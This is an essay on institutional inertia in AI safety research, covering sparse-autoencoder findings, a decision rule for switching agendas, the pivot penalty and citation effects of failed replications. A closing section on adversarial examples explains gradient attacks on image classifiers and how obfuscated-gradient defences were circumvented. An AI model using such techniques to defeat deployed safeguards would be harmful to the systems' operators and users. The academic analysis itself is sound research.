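# Institutional inertia in AI safety research after decisive findings

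## What a decisive finding is and what keeps a group on its agenda

Institutional inertia in research is a group's tendency to continue a line of work after the evidence has turned against it. There are several cases in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method in which it had invested heavily, and found that a much simpler technique did better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team would give SAE research a lower priority, but said they were not committing to give the method up.

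A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features that people may be able to interpret. Work on SAEs is an example of an agenda, which is a line of research that a group pursues over several projects, with a shared method and a shared account of why it would help. A decisive finding is one or more results that would change how an informed person with no stake in any agenda ranks them. The definition requires no stake because the people who know a method best usually also lose the most if it fails.

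Reallocation means moving people, money or compute from one agenda to another. An announcement is a separate event that can come before the reallocation, after it or without it. The reallocation lag is the time from the adverse evidence to when most of a group's effort has moved.

### Why a single result seldom settles the matter

Smith and colleagues did not think their own experiment justified a change of direction. They gave it weight because other groups had found similar failures on other tasks, and they warned that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in a method from one that someone will fix.

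One of those other failures concerned steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it writes so that a chosen concept turns up in the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. A separate language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which falls steeply if any one is low. On the larger model, at the earlier of two layers, prompting (telling the model in words to include the concept) scored 1.075. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, scored 0.602, and SAEs scored 0.191. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive.

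The first reply came within four months. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that the poor score came partly from the choice of features. Researchers usually pick a feature by looking at the text that activates it, but a feature that responds to a word doesn't necessarily make the model write that word. Arad and colleagues scored features by their effect on the output, dropped the low scorers and reached 0.546 at the same layer, close to LoRA. Some other difference in the set-up accounts for a good part of the gain, because even without the filter their SAEs scored 0.293 at that layer and 0.387 at the later one, where *AxBench* had reported 0.140. Filtering also removes the features that steer badly, so the higher average covers only the better ones.

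Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels as well. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the intervention strength for each feature separately, where Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. Their SAEs came close to LoRA but still trailed prompting. They also suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the question is whether SAEs find real structure inside a model, but prompting is the right comparison for someone who only wants the model to behave in a certain way. Their method also relies on labelled data, and much of the appeal of SAEs was that they didn't need any.

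Sixteen months after *AxBench*, the method had closed much of its gap with fine-tuning, but its critics' claim that prompting works better still held. An agenda that promised better control of models than prompting gives would therefore still rank low, but the benchmark had hardly tested the method as a tool for finding unexpected features.

Standard measures can also make a method look better than it is. An SAE is usually scored by the share of variation in the model's activity that it reproduces. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some models a few enormous values put up to 99.9% of that variation along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reproduces the rest poorly. On one model the score was 99.96%, although a third of the variation outside that direction went unexplained.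 Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in a second training run rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. This fixed part of the problem, but much of the error in reproducing the other variation remained. That error fell by 33.9% in one model and by less than 5% in the others they tested.

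Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and traced many of the apparent contradictions to differences in task, baseline and supervision. If researchers fail to find a grammatical feature, the cause may be the part of the model they chose, the constraints on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the training data or the encoding procedure. A large performance gap can be equally ambiguous. In one benchmark on controlling a model's output language, a direct method scored 84.5 and an SAE version 42.3, but the two acted on different layers, so the comparison cannot show that the SAE caused the difference.

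For these reasons, a decisive finding in AI safety is usually a set of results. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, people should by then have found convincing tasks on which SAEs beat simple alternatives, but few had. A lack of success across many attempts is harder to explain away than one failure. But this kind of evidence builds up gradually, so two careful observers may disagree by months about when it became strong enough to act on.

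### What holds a group in place

Several forces still favour the existing agenda after the evidence is strong. Specialised skills are the most obvious. People work fastest with the methods they know, and research across the sciences has measured a pivot penalty, meaning that papers have less impact the further researchers move from their earlier work. The penalty need not be severe between neighbouring topics. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the same team's later account of its change of direction, reports that its skills and tools transferred well. Team identity also matters, because a group named after a method has to explain its purpose once it drops the method. The same account has a section on whether the new work still counts as mechanistic interpretability, and concludes that it does not and that the name is unimportant.

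Hiring helps keep a group on its agenda because managers recruit for the agenda they have, and the people who join have the matching skills and expect to use them. Compute has a similar effect when an agenda needs a lot of it at the start. Smith and colleagues mention that training SAEs takes a major up-front investment, and after a group has made it, one more project with the same SAEs seems to need little more.

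Publication routines reward steady improvement on an accepted measure, whether or not the measure tracks anything useful. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it would have progressed faster if it had judged them by how well they performed on practical tasks, rather than by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with few features. Multi-year grants fund a specific plan, so changing topic may require the funder's consent or a new application. An organisation that has publicly announced a goal and a date will face questions and lose some credibility if it abandons them, even when abandoning them is right.

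Such forces can work without anyone being stubborn. *The Field of AI Alignment* illustrates this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends some months on the hard problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, and produces small but tangible results. He carries on and his funders keep paying, because they can see his output but can hardly measure its value. Over time the field fills with people like Bob. The essay is an opinion piece and has no data on how often this happens. It grants that many researchers would reject its low view of current work and that the easier problems might be the right ones. The mechanism is plausible even without that low view, because it requires only that output be easier to see than value, which is true of most research.

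Switching cost is the output lost while people learn a new topic and rebuild tools, data and reputation. Lock-in is a past commitment that makes an agenda harder to leave. A group weighing its options should count the months its staff will need to learn new methods, but not the money it has already spent on training runs, which is gone either way.

### A rule for staying or switching

A simple calculation separates the cases where staying is sensible from those where it is not. Let v_old be the value of a year's work by one person on the present agenda, and v_new the value of a year on the best alternative. Let T be the useful time left, in years, and s the working time lost in switching. Then:

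- staying yields v_old × T
- switching yields v_new × (T − s).

Suppose that a researcher-year on the old agenda was worth 1.0 before the adverse evidence and is worth 0.6 after it, that a researcher-year on the alternative is worth 1.0, and that switching takes half a year. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real group.

| Useful time left (T) | Staying | Switching |
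|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 years | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 1.8 | 2.5 |

With three years left, switching is worth 2.5 and staying is worth 1.8. With one year left, staying is worth more (0.6 versus 0.5), although the evidence against the old agenda is the same. The break-even point is s × v_new / (v_new − v_old), which here is 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25 years.

Staying on an agenda after adverse evidence is justified persistence if staying still has a higher expected value than switching, and inertia if it does not. The two look the same from outside, and an observer can tell them apart only by estimating the four quantities.

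A group that delays a switch it will eventually make loses 0.4 researcher-years per person for each year it waits, the difference between 1.0 and 0.6. If a group with three years left hesitates for 21 months, it reaches the break-even point, after which it is right to stay. By then it has lost 0.7 researcher-years per person, even though it now has a good reason not to switch.

The chance that the method can be fixed also affects the calculation. If there is an even chance that a repair will restore the old agenda to 1.0, its expected value is 0.8 a year. The break-even point then doubles to 2.5 years, and with three years left switching is only slightly better than staying, at 2.5 against 2.4. The group can do better than either by testing the repair first and switching only if it fails. If the test takes three months, the expected value is about 2.65, even if work during those months is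 worth no more than the damaged agenda's usual rate. Testing first loses its advantage over switching at once if it takes longer than about seven and a half months. An attempted repair is therefore a good reason to stay for a while, but not indefinitely.

The estimates are open to dispute. Google DeepMind's team gives enough probability to artificial general intelligence arriving within two to five years that it particularly values work that produces results in that period. With the numbers above, switching is the better choice throughout that range. Someone who expects less time should be slower to switch, unless the old agenda would produce results only after the time had run out, in which case v_old is close to zero. A reader commenting under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to the exercise itself, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important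 breakthroughs will help, and that Newton or Darwin could not have done so. This is a good reason to keep some basic research going through bad results, but it is a weak defence of any particular agenda, because the examples are all successes and the same argument would protect every failing programme equally well. The team itself calls the complete reverse-engineering of models one bet among several, and claims only that an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

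### Four dates for each case

Comparing the speed of different groups requires the same clock for all of them. Four dates provide it:

- the first strong adverse evidence
- the internal decision to change direction
- the public announcement
- the actual movement of effort.

The reallocation lag runs from the first of these to the last. Announcements are easy to date, but they are a poor guide to when a group changed its work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published on 1 December 2025, Nanda (2025) refers to blog posts he had published the day before. Those posts describe a pivot his team had made over the past year, so using them to date the change would place it too late. Using a promise of future work leads to the opposite error, a date that is too early.

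The date of the adverse evidence is usually public, though choosing which result counts as strong takes judgement. Outsiders can rarely see the internal decision unless a participant later describes it, and some groups never make a single decision. They usually can't see the movement of effort either, because organisations rarely publish how many people or how much compute each agenda receives. Outside estimates are rough. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) puts the staff working on pragmatic interpretability at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents, so the number could double and still fall within the range. Job advertisements, departures and the topics of new papers can narrow the date, but papers appear months after the work behind them began. Often the movement of effort can be dated only to a range, or to a point by which it had clearly happened.

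## What changing topics costs researchers across the sciences

The working time lost in switching topics, one of the four quantities in the decision rule, is hard to estimate for a single group. There is far more data for the sciences as a whole, because papers, patents and grant applications record what people worked on and when they moved. Economists and others who study science have used those records to measure how researchers fare after changing topics and how much it takes to make them change.

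### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. They analysed 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 onwards. The press release on Nature Asia gives 2015 as the end of the patent series, while Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* gives 2020.

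Hill and colleagues measured the distance of a move from reference lists. They counted how often a paper cited each journal and compared those counts with the counts for the same author's earlier papers. The size of the pivot is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

In this formula, a is the list of counts for the new paper and b is the list for the earlier ones. a · b multiplies the two counts for each journal and adds up the results. |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in a, and |b| is the same for b. The pivot is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if no journal appears in both lists.

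Suppose that 80% of an author's earlier references went to a psychology journal and 20% to a statistics journal. The formula then gives these values:

| References in the new paper | Pivot |
|---|---|
| 80% psychology, 20% statistics | 0 |
| 50% psychology, 50% statistics | 0.14 |
| all statistics | 0.76 |
| neither journal | 1 |

For patents, the codes that classify inventions by technology took the place of journals.

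The measure depends on each author's own record, so the same paper can be a large pivot for one author and a small one for another. Someone who changes field once and stays there makes a large pivot at first and smaller ones later, as their papers in the new field build up, so the penalty falls mostly on the first work after a move. Dashun Wang, who co-led the study, told Physics World that changing direction appears to carry a penalty "at least initially".

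The main outcome was the "hit" rate, the share of papers that were among the 5% most cited in their field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, and papers with the largest pivots 2.2% of the time. Average citations also fell as pivots grew larger, and patents showed a similar pattern. Large pivots were also harder to publish, according to Nature Asia. The hit rates cover only published work, so if the weakest projects with large pivots were never published, the true penalty is larger than these rates suggest.

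This gap could arise because weaker researchers change topics more often. To check, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. Physics World reports that in this comparison, low-pivot work was 2.1% more likely to be a hit and high-pivot work 1.8% less likely. If these are percentage points, as the size of the other figures suggests, the gap is 3.9 points within one person's work and 5.2 points in the raw comparison. Differences between people would then explain about a quarter of the raw gap. The comparison can't rule out that people change topics when their work is already going badly, which would make their later papers look worse for reasons unrelated to the change.

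The penalty appeared in nearly every field and across career stages, levels of productivity and patterns of collaboration. Hill and colleagues also found that it had grown over the five decades they studied. One plausible reason is that there is now more to learn in each field, so an outsider starts further behind.

### A test with a topic in high demand

Researchers usually choose when to change topics and which topic to move to, so it is hard to separate the disadvantages of changing from the appeal of the new topic. Someone who moves to a distant topic may simply have picked one that few people care about. COVID-19 provided a way around this problem because in 2020 many researchers moved to the same topic at once, for a reason unrelated to how their own projects were going, and demand for results was enormous.

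The team analysed 83,000 papers on COVID-19 and 2.63 million other papers from the same year. Demand for the topic gave the COVID-19 papers more impact than average, but among them, impact still fell as authors moved further from their earlier work. A virologist who turned to the new virus made a smaller pivot than a researcher from a distant field who modelled its spread, so the virologist's paper would tend to have more impact.

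This is good evidence that the penalty does not come entirely from moving to an unpopular topic. It is weaker evidence about how long the penalty lasts, because papers from 2020 appeared within months of researchers changing topics. It also comes from an emergency, when researchers had little time to learn the new field or find collaborators who knew it.

The closer comparison for a group facing a decisive finding is with people who leave an area because something has gone wrong there. Hill and colleagues studied shocks that pushed researchers out of an area and shocks that pulled them into one, and found substantial penalties in both cases, so researchers can face a penalty even when they have a good reason to leave.

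But none of these comparisons shows that the people who moved should have stayed. The study compares long moves with short ones. A group whose method has just failed is choosing between moving and doing more work on that method, which may now be worth much less than the earlier papers on it. The 7.4% hit rate for researchers who stay close to their previous work is an average over all of science, and most of that work has not recently faced strong evidence against it. Using that rate as the expected return from staying with a failed method would overstate the case for staying.

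### Objections to the study

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, obtained one evaluation of an earlier version of the study, then called *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) quotes the anonymous evaluator's praise for the study's strong data and broad applicability. The abstract of The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1* (2025) also lists concerns about the use of journals rather than fields in the analysis, the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and too little exploration of the benefits of pivoting.

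The choice of journals matters because a journal is only a rough proxy for a topic. General journals such as *Nature* publish work from across the sciences, so the measure can miss a real move between two topics whose researchers cite the same journals. Two communities can also study nearly the same question but cite different journals, in which case the measure records a long move by someone who had little to learn. Such errors would normally make the relation between distance and impact look weaker. They could exaggerate it, though, if the measure partly reflects unfamiliarity with a community's conventions rather than a lack of relevant knowledge.

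The benefits of changing fields may come later than the losses. If a researcher's first paper in a new field does poorly and the fifth does very well, the study will count the first as a large pivot with low impact and the fifth as a small pivot with high impact. The fifth paper's success then counts in favour of staying put, even though the move made both papers possible. The early loss is still real, but this timing problem is probably the most important objection for anyone deciding whether to change agenda, because the decision concerns the whole period after the move.

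Journal preferences matter mainly as a possible explanation for the growth of the penalty. If editors and reviewers have come to favour specialised work, outsiders will do worse even if learning a new field is no harder than it was in 1970. A researcher who needs publications will feel the same pressure whichever the cause, but an organisation that can judge work by its usefulness has more freedom to ignore that pressure.

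Some of the unmeasured benefits go to other people. A newcomer may bring a technique that the new field lacks, or save others the trouble of trying an idea by showing that it does not work there. These benefits may not show up in the newcomer's own citation count. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, an answer needed within weeks could be useful even if few scholars cited it afterwards.

Lost contacts and reputation seem to explain only part of the penalty experienced researchers face for changing topics. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to PhD programmes, most of whom have little reputation to lose, were also penalised for changing discipline. The cause could be a lack of training in the new field or the admissions committee's judgement that the applicant does not fit. The study found suggestive evidence that a recommendation letter from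 someone who publishes in the new discipline reduced the penalty by roughly three quarters. Among applicants who enrolled, those who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

The letter's effect is hard to interpret. It may reassure a committee that would otherwise underrate outsiders, which would mean that a large part of the penalty comes from how others judge newcomers. Or the applicants who can get a letter may already know the field better, in which case the penalty reflects a real gap in preparation that they had partly closed before applying.

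### What citations can show

Most of this research measures success by citations, which are a reasonable indicator of attention. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* treats them as a good proxy for scientific interest, but reports that they do not predict whether a finding will replicate, or hold up when others repeat the study. The title of *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* states a similar conclusion. The paper's data include 190 studies that other researchers had tried to replicate, 80 of them successfully.

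The pivot penalty shows that work gets less attention when a researcher moves far from their earlier topics. The penalty alone doesn't show that the work is less correct or useful. Attention matters to researchers who need jobs or grants, so the penalty can keep them on their current topics even if work on a new topic would be more valuable.

In AI safety, how much attention research gets can differ widely from how useful it is. If a company changes how it tests a model because of an internal report, nobody outside may cite the report. A popular method can collect citations for years without making any system safer, since each new paper on the method cites earlier ones. For a group trying to reduce risk, citations are at best a partial measure of v_old and v_new, the values of a year's work on the old and new agendas.

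### How much money it takes to move a scientist

Another way to measure switching costs is to look at what researchers demand in return for changing topics. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied this at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). Most NIH grants support ideas that scientists propose themselves, but for some competitions the agency sets aside money for a narrow subject, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers puts the typical amount set aside at $2–3 million per competition.

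He first asked whether these grants change what scientists do. Winners and losers may differ in many ways, so he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the goals of the competition, but both effects faded after four to five years.

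Myers then estimated how much money scientists would want in return for changing research direction. He knew how much each competition offered, how similar its goals were to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. He could therefore infer the amount from choices such as passing over a large grant on an unfamiliar subject to apply for a smaller one on a familiar subject. By his estimate, a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change in direction. That is more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant, and more than the whole budget of a typical targeted competition.

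According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million per year, and is qualitatively small. The draft's estimate and the published one use different measures of distance, so neither confirms the other, but both are large. In a note on the published paper's main figure, the American Economic Association stresses that scientists respond much more readily to calls that are close to their current work.

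The $4 million is the sum that would persuade a scientist to accept someone else's choice of subject, not an estimate of lost output. It includes anything that makes the change unattractive, such as a preference for the old subject or doubts about the new one. Myers notes that changes of 30% are common in his data, although few scientists can have received $4 million for making one. This is probably because scientists often change direction for their own reasons, and persuading someone who would rather stay costs much more. If so, convincing researchers with evidence may cost less than paying them to switch, and a group that rejects the evidence will be expensive to move.

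Funding scientists to change topics may be worthwhile even when switching costs are high. Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants. In his 2019 account, he said he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Funders nearly always pay for results, and scientists learning a new field have few to show at first.

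### Who enters a field when its leader is gone

Some fields change direction because new people arrive. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. It compared the small subfields in which each had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. The deaths were premature and often unexpected, so a decline in the subfield is unlikely to have caused the change that followed.

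After a leading scientist died, papers in the subfield by the scientist's former collaborators fell sharply, while papers by people who had never collaborated with the scientist rose by about 8%. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many came from researchers new to the subfield. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Entry was harder where the remaining researchers formed a close group or where the scientist's collaborators still had influence over journals and funding.

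The study is about the presence of a leader, and a death is not evidence against the leader's ideas, so it does not measure how a field responds to a decisive finding. It does show that a field can take a new direction without its established members changing theirs. If the same happens in AI safety, someone counting new papers could conclude that the field has reallocated its effort, even though the groups that built the old agenda are still working on it.

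### What happens after a failed replication

A failed replication is much closer to the adverse evidence that concerns a research group. Someone repeats a study, usually with new participants and the same method, and the original effect does not appear. If other researchers notice, they should rely on the original study less and cite it less often or more critically.

Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, tracked citations of 98 psychology articles from 2008 that were subject to replication attempts published in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations by only 5% to 9% on average compared with successful ones, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

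Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, used a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They compared each paper's citations before and after the failure, rather than comparing it with different papers that had replicated, and allowed for the usual rise and fall in citations as a paper ages. The average predicted number of citations per year fell by 14%, from 24.09 to 20.82.

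In the main model, each further year after the failed replication reduced citations by about another 9%. At that rate, a paper would receive about half its expected citations after six years, but this is an extrapolation because few papers had six years of data after the failure. The immediate drop disappeared in one alternative model, but the downward trend afterwards appeared in every model.

These results are more compatible than they seem. Von Hippel's sample was small, so a modest decline could easily have escaped statistical detection. A later account in The Good Science Project's newsletter says that studies that failed to replicate were still cited just as much as those that succeeded. This goes further than the original result, a small estimated reduction with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. Other criticism of the same papers, or a general change in psychology's standards,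 may have caused part of the decline that Clark and colleagues found.

Even the larger estimate looks small next to the change in belief that a failed replication can justify. *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the Reproducibility Project, a large effort to repeat published psychology experiments. A failed replication in that project lowered the median probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 6%. Holzmeister and colleagues call the evidence on citations mixed, mentioning two studies that found no effect alongside the 14% decline, and conclude that researchers update their beliefs only to a limited extent.

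Researchers can have good reasons to keep citing a study that failed to replicate. They may be criticising it, or using a part of it that the replication did not test. Clark and colleagues report earlier estimates that 3% to 12% of later citations were negative, so criticism explains only a small share. The replication may also have been weak. Holzmeister and colleagues say that the Reproducibility Project's studies were often too small to detect effects that were real but smaller than first reported, so some scholars had defensible reasons to keep trusting an original result.

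Citations are a slow and indirect sign of a change in research. A paper that appears this year may rest on work from two years ago, and its authors may keep an old reference after they have stopped relying on the finding. The rate at which citations fall therefore doesn't measure the reallocation lag. It suggests that publishing adverse evidence has little immediate effect on people who never see it, which is a different problem from people seeing the evidence and staying with the topic anyway.

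A team that includes Lukas Wallrich and Lukas Röseler is conducting a larger study. For their conference talk *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (2026), they used a database of more than 1,000 replications from several fields to compare studies that failed to replicate with matched studies. They describe the analysis as preliminary and give no figures in their abstract.

### How far this applies to AI safety

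Moving to a nearby topic should be easier in AI safety than in biomedicine or psychology. A biomedical laboratory may depend on particular animals, instruments and technicians that become less useful if the subject changes. Much experimental work in AI safety uses the same programming tools, openly available models and kind of computing hardware, whatever the agenda. Someone who has trained sparse autoencoders already knows how to run a language model, record its internal activity and test an intervention. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that its skills transferred well, which fits this account, although a team describing its own successful change is not a neutral source.

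AI safety is also a young field, so fewer people have spent decades on one method. Many projects last only months, so groups can often stop without leaving work half finished. Researchers in the field often know people who work on other agendas. If the effect of recommendation letters on PhD applicants reflects the value of such contacts, a researcher who moves within the field should face a smaller penalty than an outsider.

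An interpretability researcher who makes a longer move, such as to decision theory or international regulation, gives up most of the shared tools and has to learn a different standard of evidence. Some agendas also require skills that take years to learn. Across the sciences, the setback grows the further researchers move from their previous topic. That probably holds in AI safety too, even if a short move sets them back little.

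The journal measure would be a poor way to check, because machine learning researchers publish mainly at a few large conferences and on preprint servers, so papers on unrelated agendas may cite nearly the same venues. The formula would then record a small pivot for someone who had learned a new method from scratch. A measure based on the content of papers, or on the software and data they use, would work better, though it would still miss researchers in companies whose work stays private.

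The figures also don't show how long it takes to switch topics. A hit rate of 2.2% is consistent with a new topic taking three months to learn or two years, and the $4 million needed to get a biomedical scientist to switch includes preferences and costs that an AI researcher may not share. The half-year switching time in the earlier example is plausible for a move to a nearby topic, but none of these studies can confirm it.

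### Whether AI assistance makes switching easier

The main data on the pivot penalty end in 2015 and the COVID-19 papers date from 2020, so both predate AI agents that can write and test software or carry out parts of a research project. If these agents help newcomers find the important papers, learn the tools and rebuild experiments, the penalty today could be smaller than the published estimates.

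In the decision rule, an agent that halves the time lost in switching also halves the break-even point, from 1.25 years to about seven and a half months with the earlier numbers. An agent that doubles productivity on both agendas but leaves the learning time unchanged does not alter the break-even point. We should therefore expect easier switching only if agents help newcomers more than people who already know the subject.

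It is unclear how much AI agents make changing topics easier. They can do routine programming that a newcomer hasn't learned, but they help less with an unfamiliar community's doubts about the newcomer or with the newcomer's poor sense of which questions matter. Experts may also get more from agents than newcomers do, because they can tell when the output is wrong.

The nearest large-scale evidence covers which topics researchers choose, but does not measure what they lose by changing topics. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a January 2026 study in which James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues examined 41 million papers. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not and advanced faster in their careers, but AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Productive researchers may have adopted the tools first, and established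 fields may have more data for the tools to use. Still, the study suggests that making research easier can lead to more work on existing topics, even if changing topics has also become easier.

AI agents may also carry refuted findings into new work. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that an AI system that searches the literature can find a refuted claim and miss the refutation. Its example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Early papers consistently reported positive results, but a large replication across many laboratories in 2016 found little support for the effect. An agent asked in 2026 for ways to improve self-control could find the early papers, miss the replication and recommend experiments on an effect that probably does not exist.

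The argument is a warning, without a measurement of how often this happens. It is plausible because authors rarely cite replications, so a system that follows references from the original studies would seldom reach failed replications. The same risk applies to a newcomer who relies on an agent to choose a topic in AI safety, where adverse results often appear in blog posts. An agent that misses those posts could make it easier for the newcomer to join an agenda that its specialists have begun to leave.

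## Academic research on norm-bounded adversarial examples since 2018

The first case comes from universities, where nobody can order a whole field to change its agenda. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture with changes too small for a person to see. Other researchers began to publish ways to produce such changes and to defend against them. By the middle of 2018 there was good evidence that most of the defences tested did not work, and a serious argument that even a working defence would do little for security. Researchers were still publishing on the same problem eight years later.

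### A problem with one number to improve

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model err. Much of the research concerns a narrower case, the norm-bounded adversarial example, in which the attacker starts from a picture that the model labels correctly and may alter it only by a fixed mathematical distance. Let x be the picture, f(x) the label that the model gives it, and δ the list of changes to its pixels. The attacker has to find a δ that meets two conditions:

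- f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)
- ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖p is the size of the change, ε is the limit on that size, and p determines how to measure it. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any pixel. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and with p = 0, it is the number of pixels that differ. A common choice is p = ∞ and ε = 8/255. Image files usually record brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so this attacker may lighten or darken each pixel by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range.

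In the usual attack, the attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error (the gradient) and moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error. The attacker then trims any change that exceeds the limit and repeats the process, often hundreds of times. A defence's score is the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly after the attack.

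Norm-bounded adversarial examples suited university research. The changes are so small that they should never alter what a picture shows, so researchers already know the right label for every altered picture. Experiments use public datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and cost little by the standards of machine learning. Anyone can compare a new defence with earlier ones on a single number. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Ian Goodfellow and the others who established this measure meant it as a toy problem and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems.

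### Whether the problem mattered for security

Goodfellow also co-authored that paper, the best-known critique of the agenda. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty recent papers on defences followed much the same rules, and that many cited security as their motivation. They then considered what real attackers can do, and sorted attackers by the inputs they are free to use.

| Type of input | What the attacker may do | Example |
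|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Change a given input so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally, cropped to evade detection |
| Non-suspicious | Use any input that seems genuine to a person | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| Content-constrained | Use any input that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware |
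| Unconstrained | Use any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The taxonomy also covers what the attacker knows about the model, whether the attacker needs a specific error or just any error, and whether the defender can adapt after seeing an attack. Most of the papers on defences came closest to the top row of the table. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system in which the attacker needed an undetectable change, but found no compelling example. Being hard to notice often helps an attacker, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one.

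Researchers' favourite example was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars have to allow for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

The mathematical distance is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet for most pictures it counts as a large change whatever the value of p. If a classifier gets some ordinary pictures wrong, an attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until one is misclassified. Many defences made this attack easier by making the model less accurate on such pictures.

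Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the best available defence for MNIST, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within the usual limits on the size of changes. They let the attacker change the background freely but not the digit, so a person could still read it. The defence had no robustness to this attack. In a second attack, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, which took a median of six attempts to succeed and required no knowledge of the model. The experiment did not refute the defence's designers, who had claimed protection only against small changes, but it is hard to see why a real attacker would keep to small changes.

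The critique described its own scenarios as sketches, and someone could have found a convincing case later. Goodfellow partly dissented in the paper, arguing that research on small changes can be useful basic science with later benefits for security. The paper as a whole left researchers the choice of studying a realistic attacker or giving a more specific reason for studying small changes, which would probably not be security.

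### Whether the defences worked

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had made a different criticism five months earlier in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, leaving out those with mathematical proofs of robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which made the attacker's search fail without removing the adversarial examples.

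Such a defence might clean each picture before classifying it, for example by rounding the pixel values. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the search stalls and the model appears robust. Athalye and colleagues noticed that the cleaned picture was nearly identical to the original, so they ran the cleaning step but calculated the gradient as though it had left the picture unchanged. With this and two related techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. With no other protection added, accuracy under attack was between 0% and 9% for six defences and 55% for the other.

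Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly, held up much better than the other defences. On CIFAR-10 it kept 47% accuracy against changes limited to about 8/255, still far below the 95% that an ordinary classifier reached on unaltered pictures. Redwood Research later tried the method on text.

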